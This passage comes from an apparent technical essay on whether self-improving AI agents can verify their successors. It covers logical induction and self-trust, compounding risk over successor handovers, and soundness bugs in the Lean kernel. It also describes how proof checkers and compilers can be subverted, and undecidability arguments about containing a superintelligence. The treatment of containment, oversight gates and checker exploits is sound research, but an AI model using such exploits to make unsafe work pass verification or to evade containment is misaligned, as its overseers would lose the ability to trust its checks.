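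The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to calculate P. No algorithm could calculate P to any desired precision. With such an algorithm, a computer could go through all sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation to a growing list, always keeping the probability of the whole list above 0. The result would be a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic whose sentences a computer could recognise, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

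A more serious weakness for the parent is that the system cannot accept its own reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that any coherent P that satisfies the principle gives probability 0 to the statement R, "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle". The argument uses a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the principle would give "P(H) < 1" probability 1, so P(H) would also be 1, which is a contradiction. P(H) is therefore 1, and since H is equivalent to "P(H) < 1", the system is certain that P(H) is below 1. But R implies, by the same argument carried out inside the language, that P(H) is 1. The system is certain that P(H) is not 1, so R has probability 0. A parent with these probabilities would be certain that a successor with the same probabilities is either incoherent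 or wrong about itself, if only by an infinitesimal amount. A commenter recalled that Christiano also had a proof against versions of R that allow a margin of error, at least for small enough margins.

The procrastination paradox also returns. Let pₙ be the probability that somebody presses the button on day n or later, and suppose that agent n presses it only if pₙ₊₁ is below 1. If every pₙ is 1, every agent leaves the button to the next. These probabilities are consistent, because pₙ = pₙ₊₁, but nobody ever presses the button. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* discusses this for reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about the probable output of programs that consult the same device. In the comments, one participant thought that giving less weight to later days would probably solve the problem, but doubted that this is always what we want, because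 a wonderful civilisation that ends after some fixed time would then be almost as good as one that never ends.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction supplies an algorithm, but its probabilities become coherent only in the limit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted to describe good reasoning about mathematical facts that nobody has had time to work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such facts. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

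Their construction is a market that runs for infinitely many days. On day n it has access to the theorems proved so far, for example every theorem with a proof in PA of at most n characters. It sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price serves as the sentence's probability.

A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only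 what it spends before the proof appears, and after that it gains 50 cents a day forever.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theory whose axioms a computer can list. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, keeps each within a budget, combines their orders and looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit.

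Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. For the sentence "on day n, my price is below 50 cents", a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would leave no price that works. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. With one such sentence for each day n, the sentence's price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. Christiano's system gives the same answer, but here a computation produces it.

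The criterion implies that if an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the probability of φₙ on day n approaches 1, no matter how long the proofs are. If it kept dropping below 99%, a trader could keep profiting by buying the underpriced theorems and waiting for their proofs. For each input n, PA proves that the Goodstein program halts on n, so the probability on day n that it halts on n approaches 1. PA cannot settle whether the program halts on every input, and the probability that it does converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

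Consistency follows the same pattern. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If T is consistent, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to T having no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1. The same holds for other consistent theories, including stronger ones, such as ZFC for an inductor based on PA. But the probability of Con(T), the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction of any length, does not approach 0 or 1.

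Garrabrant and colleagues point out that these results alone are not impressive, since a program that presumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. But a logical inductor can also learn to recognise inconsistent theories before finding a contradiction, which such a program cannot do. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for it to have found by then.

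This avoids part of the problem that bounded provers had. A parent could not prove in a single argument that its successor is right at every limit on proof length. But the parent can consider a separate claim for each n, that a successor acting on proofs of up to f(n) symbols causes no accident within f(n) steps. If T is consistent and describes the plant correctly, each claim is a true statement about a finite computation, so T proves it. The probability of the nth claim on day n therefore approaches 1, even if nobody writes out the proofs.

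### Trust in later probabilities

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own future probabilities. In rough form, the self-trust theorem is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

So the probability of φ, given that its probability will later exceed 95%, is at least about 95%, even if φ seems unlikely today. This is the closest probabilistic counterpart of □P → P.

The exact theorem blurs the condition "above p": the condition counts fully when the later probability is clearly above p and only partly when it is just above. A sharp condition would make the theorem false. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ is below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor's current probability for φ given that condition should be about 0, but the sharp theorem would require at least 0.5. With the blur, the inductor can defer to its later probabilities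 in general and still expect them to be wrong about paradoxical sentences like φ.

Related theorems cover expected values, which an agent needs to hand over a decision. Suppose the parent gives each of two valve settings an expected value of 50. It expects its successor, after more calculation, to rate one at 80 and the other at 20, but cannot tell which. If the parent accepts those later ratings, handing over is worth 80, because the successor will choose the better setting. This satisfies the Vingean principle, because the parent does not need to predict the choice. In general, the expected value of the highest later rating is never lower than the highest current expected value. An agent that trusts its successor's ratings therefore loses nothing by handing over the decision, provided that the successor has the same goal and the handover itself does not reduce the expected value.

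*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as "strong trust in their own reasoning process". But these guarantees hold only in the limit. Errors shrink towards zero as the days pass, with no guarantee of how large they are on any given day. A logical inductor remains one even if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days. An agent could therefore rate every action safe for its first billion days and still meet the criterion. The 2016 paper calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on.

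The self-trust theorem is also about later states of the same inductor, whereas a self-improving agent may build a successor with a different design. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists work on this problem, including a post titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*.

### Approving a successor by expected value

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need fewer suspicious-looking devices to get around the obstacle. Demski also thinks expected value describes how agents act better than proof does. Demski would prove safety properties of the whole system rather than the safety of every action, prove that these properties persist under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

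Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's lemma. By this lemma, if T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The proof starts from the tautology P → (□P → P). T proves this, so by C1 and C2 it also proves □P → □(□P → P). Combined with the hypothesis, this gives □P → P. By C1, T then proves □(□P → P), so by the hypothesis it proves P. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor C3.

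Demski and colleagues work towards this programme in a March 2025 paper. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. Ordinary maximisers of expected value do not always trust their later selves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses money, so the ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, an agent evaluates actions by its original probabilities, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

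In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation, in a single step. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything with one choice, and no agent has to trust another whose decisions it cannot foresee.

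The earlier version chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too. To prove that this agent does not prefer to modify itself, the paper must assume that such coordination failures never occur. It calls this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then looks for narrower ones.

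These theorems do not yet show how an agent could approve a more capable successor. They cover only modifications that fix particular responses in advance and always succeed. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may also be indifferent, and then nothing stops it from doing so. And value is judged by the agent's own beliefs, so an agent with badly wrong beliefs about the plant can approve its successors just as readily.

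Expected value has its own problem with actions that the agent is certain it will not take. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability 0, so the expected value conditional on taking it is undefined, and coherence does not prevent the agent from treating that action as worthless.

Some researchers would rather keep part of the system fixed, such as its learning algorithm, and let the rest become very capable. This might avoid the need for a theory of full self-improvement. Demski doubts this works when nobody knows what algorithm the trained system has learned, because the system may contain agents with their own views about self-improvement.

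### How errors add up

Suppose that at each handover, if all earlier ones went well, the successor has a probability ε of not being what its parent believed it to be. If nobody corrects such faults, the probability that all N handovers go well is (1 − ε)^N.

| Risk per handover | 10 handovers | 100 handovers | 1,000 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
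| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A successor that is 99% likely to be sound may be acceptable if it is the only replacement and people can undo it, but a series of 100 such successors would more likely than not include an unsound one.

If we know only that each handover from one generation to the next has a 1% risk of failure, the risk that at least one of 100 handovers fails could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is about 63% if the failures are independent. It is 1% if they can only fail together, through a shared mistake such as an error in the description of the plant. It is 100% if exactly one handover is bound to fail and each is equally likely to be the one.

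Self-trust prevents an agent from losing confidence in safety merely because it defers to a successor, apart from the approximation errors in the theorem. Suppose the last agent in a line takes one action, and only if it considers that action at least 99% likely to be safe. An agent that trusts this probability also assigns a probability of at least 99%, and so does every agent before it. But if each of 100 handovers also has a 0.1% risk of producing a faulty successor, the first agent can count on only 0.99 × 0.905, or about 90%. If its own threshold is 99%, it cannot approve the line.

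A parent system could approve a line of successors whose later members follow stricter rules. To keep the total risk of a faulty handover below 1% forever, the parent might allow 0.5% for the first handover, 0.25% for the second and half as much each time after that. By the 20th handover, the allowance is about one in 100 million. A schedule that tightens more slowly allows 0.6%/k² for the kth handover, which also adds up to just under 1%. It allows 15 in a million for the 20th handover and six in a billion for the 1,000th. The result is another ladder, with a stricter limit at each step, but it never has to end if assurance can keep improving.

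The errors must shrink fast enough to keep the total risk bounded. If the risk at the kth handover is 1%/k, the risks add up to 7.5% over 1,000 handovers and 21% over a billion, and the sum eventually passes any limit. The theorems about logical inductors guarantee that errors approach zero but not how quickly, so the parent cannot use them to tell whether its total risk stays bounded.

Very small risk estimates are also hard to justify. The parent cannot rely on an estimate of one in a billion if there is a 0.1% chance that the reasoning behind it contains a serious mistake. Inspection between generations may help more. If inspectors catch nine out of ten faulty successors before they do any damage, a risk of 0.1% per handover falls to 0.01%, and the probability that 100 handovers all go well rises from 90.5% to 99%. This assumes that inspectors still catch nine out of ten faulty successors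 as the successors become more capable.

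## Proof checkers verified by other proof checkers

All the proof-based designs above assume that the parent can check a proof without error. But the checker is a program, and programs have bugs. Developers of proof checkers face a practical version of the parent's problem, because the best tool for verifying a proof checker is usually another proof checker that uses a similar logic.

Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, asked "Who checks the checker?" and noted that the logic could be inconsistent or the program could be faulty. Harrison also described a relaxed view of the danger, in which theorem provers do have bugs, but an accidental bug is unlikely to produce an apparent proof of a result that somebody cares about, and mistakes in the specification are more likely. This view is reasonable as long as nobody is searching for the bugs.

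### The kernel and two questions about it

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs. Most of its code searches for proofs, fills in routine steps and displays results. Mistakes in that code do little harm if a small trusted program, called the kernel, has to check every finished proof before it is accepted. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), is about 400 lines of OCaml. Lean, a newer system that many mathematicians use, has a larger kernel written in C++.

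For a kernel that checks proofs in a theory T, a user would like to know two things:

- **Correct implementation.** For every text p and sentence P, if the kernel accepts p as a proof of P, then p really is a proof of P in T.
- **Sound logic.** For every sentence P, if T proves P, then P is true.

T can prove the first claim, even about a kernel for T itself. If T is consistent, it cannot prove the second claim or even its own consistency, so proving either requires a stronger assumption. Harrison treated the two claims as separate goals.

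A user needs both a consistent logic and a correct kernel. Even a correct kernel accepts proofs of 0 = 1 if its logic is inconsistent, and a faulty kernel may accept them even if its logic is consistent.

Using a proof assistant to verify its own kernel is somewhat circular, since a kernel that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own correctness. A self-verification proof still helps catch accidental bugs, because writing it requires working through every case in the code, and such a bug is unlikely to be one that makes the kernel accept a flawed proof of its own correctness.

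### What HOL can prove about HOL

Every expression in HOL has a type. The basic types are bool, which contains the two truth values, and ind, a type of unspecified individuals. For any two types there is also a type of functions from one to the other. *HOL Light*, an overview of the system, lists three mathematical axioms, including the axiom of infinity, by which ind has infinitely many members.

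To prove the logic sound, Harrison interpreted each type as a set, which requires a universe large enough to hold all of these sets. There are 4 functions from bool to bool, 16 from those 4 functions to bool, and 65,536 from those 16 to bool. If the base type ind is finite, every type built by forming function types is also finite, and any infinite set is large enough to hold them all. HOL has an infinite type, so it can prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

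If ind is infinite, the type of functions from ind to bool is larger than ind, the next type is larger again, and the universe has to be larger than every type in this series. Plain HOL cannot prove that such a universe exists. Harrison therefore added an axiom which states that some set I is larger than ind, and that the power set of any set smaller than I is also smaller than I. The two results are:

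HOL ⊢ Con(HOL without infinity)

HOL + the new axiom ⊢ Con(HOL)

The two proofs are identical except for the existence of the universe. Gödel's theorem makes only one extra axiom necessary, and anybody can inspect it. Fallenstein and Kumar built on Harrison's formalisation, and their reflection principle requires a similar assumption.

Harrison verified a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel and left out the rules for definitions. Those rules can also make a logic inconsistent. Suppose a user defines c as "any two objects of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type. This is true if α has one member and false if α is bool. If the kernel recorded c as a plain truth value with no mention of α, it would prove both c and not-c, so it has to reject such definitions.

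In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved that the logic's rules, including those for definitions, are sound in any universe of sets with certain properties. They specified these properties but did not prove that such a universe exists. They also proved that an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, follows those rules. Candle, a later version of HOL Light written in CakeML, extends the guarantee to the machine code of the whole prover. If the assumed universe exists and the computer works as specified, Candle never presents a false sentence as a theorem.

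### A prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa, which Jared Davis developed at the University of Texas at Austin, comes closest to the self-improving agents of the earlier sections. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only very small steps, so its proofs are extremely long. A user can propose a new checker that accepts larger steps. Milawa switches to the new checker once it has a proof, in its own logic, of

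□′P → □P for every P,

where □′P means that the new checker accepts some proof of P, and □P means that P has a proof in the original small steps. Davis used this method to install a series of about ten checkers, each verified with the help of the one before.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the required statement compares two notions of proof and doesn't claim that what either one proves is true. After the switch, Milawa accepts P when it has established only that a small-step proof of P exists. Its program therefore infers P from □P, although its logic doesn't prove that this inference is safe in general.

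The plant's parent could likewise accept any successor that provably followed the same rule, but could not then prove that its later descendants were safe. For Milawa, Davis and Magnus Myreen supplied the missing proof from outside the system, showing in HOL4 that Milawa's logic and its rule for replacing checkers are sound. Their proof also covers the machine code that runs Milawa. The proof is possible because HOL is much stronger than Milawa's logic.

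### Rocq and Lean

Rocq, formerly called Coq, treats a proof of P as a program whose type is P, so checking a proof means checking a type. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computing both. This procedure is certain to finish only if the logic has normalisation, meaning that every such computation ends. Normalisation also implies consistency, because a proof of a contradiction would compute to a finished form, and no finished form has a contradiction as its type. Rocq therefore cannot prove its own normalisation unless it is inconsistent.

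The MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, proves in Rocq that a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic accepts a proof only if the rules allow it. Although this result is about a program, its proof needs an assumption about the logic. The project assumes normalisation as an axiom to show that the checker always gives an answer.

Lean's logic is similar, but Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that it lacks some properties that would make verification easier. Carneiro had earlier shown that an older version of the logic is consistent if ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every natural number *n*. Lean 4 added features that this proof does not cover, although Sebastian Ullrich later dealt with some of them.

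Lean4Lean is a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and this work exposed a soundness bug that the developers then fixed. The largest gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members, as with lists or the natural numbers. Carneiro writes that the rules needed for these types "are not yet pinned down". Several of Lean's recent bugs also occurred in this area.

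### The soundness bugs of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, a famous open problem, states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, which relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

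skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. An inductive type can have a parameter that none of its members use. When such a type appeared inside the definition of another, the kernel built a simplified copy without the unused parameter, so it never checked what the user had supplied there. An ill-formed expression in that position could lead to a proof of False, Lean's standard contradiction. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the expression, but the disproof used a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura called this "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

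Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. Kumar's company uses Candle, and a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* calls the disproof a cheeky part of the company's launch.

Days before this discovery, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel bug. The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list four soundness bugs, a soundness issue in the module system and one possible soundness issue. These include both July bugs. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove False.

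AI systems helped find at least five of these nine problems:

| Fault | Finder | Effect on re-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check for undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Re-checking in a separate process stops it |
| Unchecked unused parameters | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Lean4Lean has the same bug; a separate checker, nanoda, does not |
| Equality test that depended on earlier queries | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejects both known exploits |
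| Wrong answer about whether an expression is a proposition | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean probably would not |
| Overflow in a memory counter | Selsam, with internal models | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime are safe |

The fault in the equality test was subtle because every result it stored was correct. The kernel's test never calls two different expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so it would confirm the third equation if it had already tested the other two. Its results therefore depended on the order of the tests. With a carefully built input, this produced an induction rule whose parts did not match, which led to a proof of False.

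Judging by the developers' descriptions and fixes, all nine problems were errors in the code rather than flaws in Lean's logic. The distinction is less clear for inductive types, because their rules are not yet written down and nobody can fully check the kernel against them.

Rocq has a longer record. The MetaCoq team counted about one critical bug a year in its kernel, again mostly in the implementation. Flaws in the logic itself are rarer, but they do occur. Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 that Per Martin-Löf's first type theory was inconsistent, and in 2013 Coq users found that Coq's rule for recursive definitions contradicted an extra axiom that many people had thought safe. The consistency proofs discussed here would not have prevented the faults in the table.

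### Independent re-checking

A second kernel written by other people can protect against many coding errors. Lean (2026) lists several such kernels and notes that disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. If two kernels each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof by accident, and their faults were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be one in 10,000.

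That calculation does not apply to a false proof designed to pass both kernels. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated bug that made it fail to verify a type name in one kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a place the official kernel did not check. Bailey's project had fixed the nanoda bug shortly before, so the postmortem concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date.

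Kernels may also be less independent than they seem. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean derives directly from the official C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs, as it did in the Collatz case. nanoda's developers worked separately, but their checker also accepted the false proof based on the wrong answer about propositions. Agreement on ordinary mathematics does not reveal these faults, even when about a dozen checkers accept the whole library, as they do in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

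The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed proofs by AI. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and has one or more kernels check it outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file. These steps stop a submission from changing what the theorem means or tampering with the kernel's memory. Comparator alone did not stop the Collatz bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because the kernel accepted the exported proof.

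### The layers below the checker

A correct kernel still depends on the software that runs it. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free objects no longer in use. The counter was a signed 32-bit number, so after about 2.1 billion references it overflowed and became negative. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the runtime free an object that the kernel was still using, and turn this into a proof of False. Lean4Lean uses the same runtime, so even a complete proof that its source code is correct would not rule out such an attack.

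Another fault lay outside the kernel's rules, in a function that extracts part of a string. The security firm Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual check marks beside a meaningless proof. The September release fixed a memory error in the function and a mismatch between its definition in Lean's logic and the code that the computer ran. It also stopped supporting older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean accept false results.

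The compiler is another layer that users have to trust. ammkrn, Bailey's online name, includes it among the assumptions that remain when somebody uses an external checker. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could betray that trust without leaving a trace in any source code:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the source code of a particular program, such as a proof checker, and inserts a hidden flaw when compiling it.
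2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this altered compiler and then restores the original, clean source code.

Anyone who compiles the compiler's clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. Neither proving the checker's source correct nor reading the compiler's source can reveal the flaw. Lean would be a natural target, since much of Lean is written in Lean. In a discussion of Lean4Lean in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), one user asked whether anybody wanted to implement Thompson's idea in Lean 4.

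CakeML's developers reduce this risk by running their compiler inside HOL4, which produces the machine code together with a proof that it matches the source. An attacker would then have to corrupt HOL4, which runs on software built with an ordinary compiler. David A. Wheeler proposed a test that doesn't need formal proofs. A user compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build process is reproducible, the final program should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. A hidden change will cause a mismatch unless the second compiler contains it too.

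Both methods assume that the hardware works correctly. The proofs for Milawa and Candle describe what each machine instruction should do, and only the chip's manufacturer can provide evidence that the physical processor does it.

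## Undecidability arguments about AI behaviour

Löb's theorem limits what a prover can establish about a prover like itself. Several authors conclude much more broadly that nobody can verify an advanced AI system at all, and most of them argue from undecidability. A yes-or-no question about all programs is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. These arguments use well-established theorems, but they often fail in moving from all programs to a particular AI system.

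### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that it is undecidable. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When we run D on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts our assumption, so no such program can exist.

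A short reduction carries this over to harm. Take any program p and any input i, suppose that p has no connection to the chemical plant, and consider this program:

```
run p on i
open the drain valve
```

For any program p and input i, one can write a second program that simulates p on i and then opens a valve in its last line. The second program opens the valve exactly when p halts on i. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens the valve would therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument applies if the last line takes any other harmful action.

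Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. Suppose it lacks it, and let q be a program that has it. For any p and i, we can write a program that first runs p on i and then behaves like q. It has the property if p halts on i, and lacks it otherwise, so an algorithm that recognised the property would solve the halting problem. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

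Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains any instruction that operates the valve. A program with no such instruction and no other way to reach the valve is safe in that respect, whatever it computes.

### All programs and one program

For any single program and input, the answer to the halting question is either yes or no, so an algorithm that just prints the right answer is correct. Undecidability arises only when one algorithm has to handle infinitely many cases. The division program halts on every input that its assumptions allow, and the proof took a paragraph. Halting is just as easy to prove for some whole classes of programs. For example, a program always halts if the number of passes through each loop is fixed before that loop starts.

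Even if a verifier may answer "don't know", it cannot be sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe program, and also approve every safe one. Suppose a verifier did both, and run it alongside the program being checked. Either we would see the program open the valve, or the verifier would eventually approve it. We would get the right answer in every case, which the reduction above rules out. A search for proofs in T is one such verifier, so if T is sound, some program never opens the valve although T cannot prove it. This is another way to derive Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

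In practice, a programmer whose safe program fails verification can rewrite it. Even if nobody knows whether p halts in the two-line program above, the programmer can add a condition to the last line so that the valve opens only if the reactor is cold. The new program never opens the valve while the reactor is hot, whether or not p halts.

The Löbian obstacle is harder to avoid in this way because it concerns a particular program, the gatekeeper, which designers have a reason to want. T cannot prove that the gatekeeper will refuse action 7.

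### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, applies the reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper assumes that the AI has at least one harmful action available, that its program can simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program), and that the state of the world may supply any program as input. It defines containment as running the AI on an input if and only if this will not harm humans, and proves that no algorithm can do this for every input.

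The theorem is correct, but "if and only if" requires a gate that blocks all harmful runs and no harmless ones. A gate that blocks every run not proven safe fails this standard, although it lets no harmful run through if its proofs are sound. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any method of deciding whether a machine is harmful has some positive error rate, even in the best case. That is right if errors include blocking harmless runs, but undecidability does not mean that a gate must approve harmful ones.

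They also assume that predicting harm requires simulating the AI, but the division proof shows that this is not always true. They argue that formal verification suits only highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. But the language does not determine whether a particular program can be verified, since programmers could write the division program in any Turing-complete language.

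The paper illustrates the practical difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines that leave the most marks on a blank tape before halting, for a given number of states. No algorithm identifies them for every number of states, but even a hard instance of an undecidable problem may have a proof. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the case of five states and two symbols by determining whether each such machine halts, and checked the result in Rocq.

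Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to the containment paper within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers are interested in particular programs. The general undecidability result doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, just as Pythagoras' theorem is provable even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement.

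This point is not enough by itself, because the reduction also works for one particular program. That program takes p and i as input, runs p on i and then opens the valve, and no algorithm can predict its behaviour on all inputs. CSER therefore adds that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that even a very capable AI would not need to, because the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary.

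An AI could safely run arbitrary programs if they had no way to cause harm. The containment proof assumes as much, since it treats running the Turing machine as harmless because the machine is isolated from the outside world. Whether the whole program causes harm is undecidable only because its next instruction, which runs if the machine halts, is harmful. Isolation is much harder to maintain for an AI that talks to people or controls equipment. CSER also grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle.

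### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues (2025) propose making the question decidable by building AI systems from verified parts and ensuring that they always halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, summarises part of their case by saying that if a machine is certain to halt and has only finitely many possible inputs, someone can in principle check every case.

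A system built from verified parts is itself verified only if the rules for combining the parts preserve the verified property. For example, two pumps may each be safe alone but burst a pipe when they run together. If the rules preserve the property, an induction on how systems are put together proves it for infinitely many systems at once.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For any program p, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps (on a fixed input) and opens the drain valve if p has halted by then. This program halts on every input, and it opens the valve on some input if and only if p halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program of this kind is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The exhaustive check also requires that there be finitely many inputs, and even then it may take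 far too long.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee has to cover all possible finite hardware, because a self-modifying system may change its configuration. The objection relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure, and therefore none can decide whether a given sentence is one of them. But a safety claim is one sentence, or a few, and the theorem does not rule out proving a particular sentence for every finite structure. The division proof, for instance, covers numbers of every size. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that safety is decidable for any fixed finite structure, which may be all the owner of one machine needs.

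### Compliance and complexity

Since 2025, researchers have tried to derive new limits on verifying AI in a series of preprints (papers released before peer review). *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of the incompleteness theorem.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than they are.

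The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Chaitin's theorem states that for any sound theory T that can express statements of the form "K(x) > n", there is a limit on n beyond which T proves none of them, although infinitely many are true. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in T until it finds one that some string x has complexity above a million, then prints x. Suppose also that the program, including its description of T, takes 10,000 bits. If it ever finished, it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, so T has no such proof for any x. A larger n adds only a few digits to the program, so the argument also works for every larger n.

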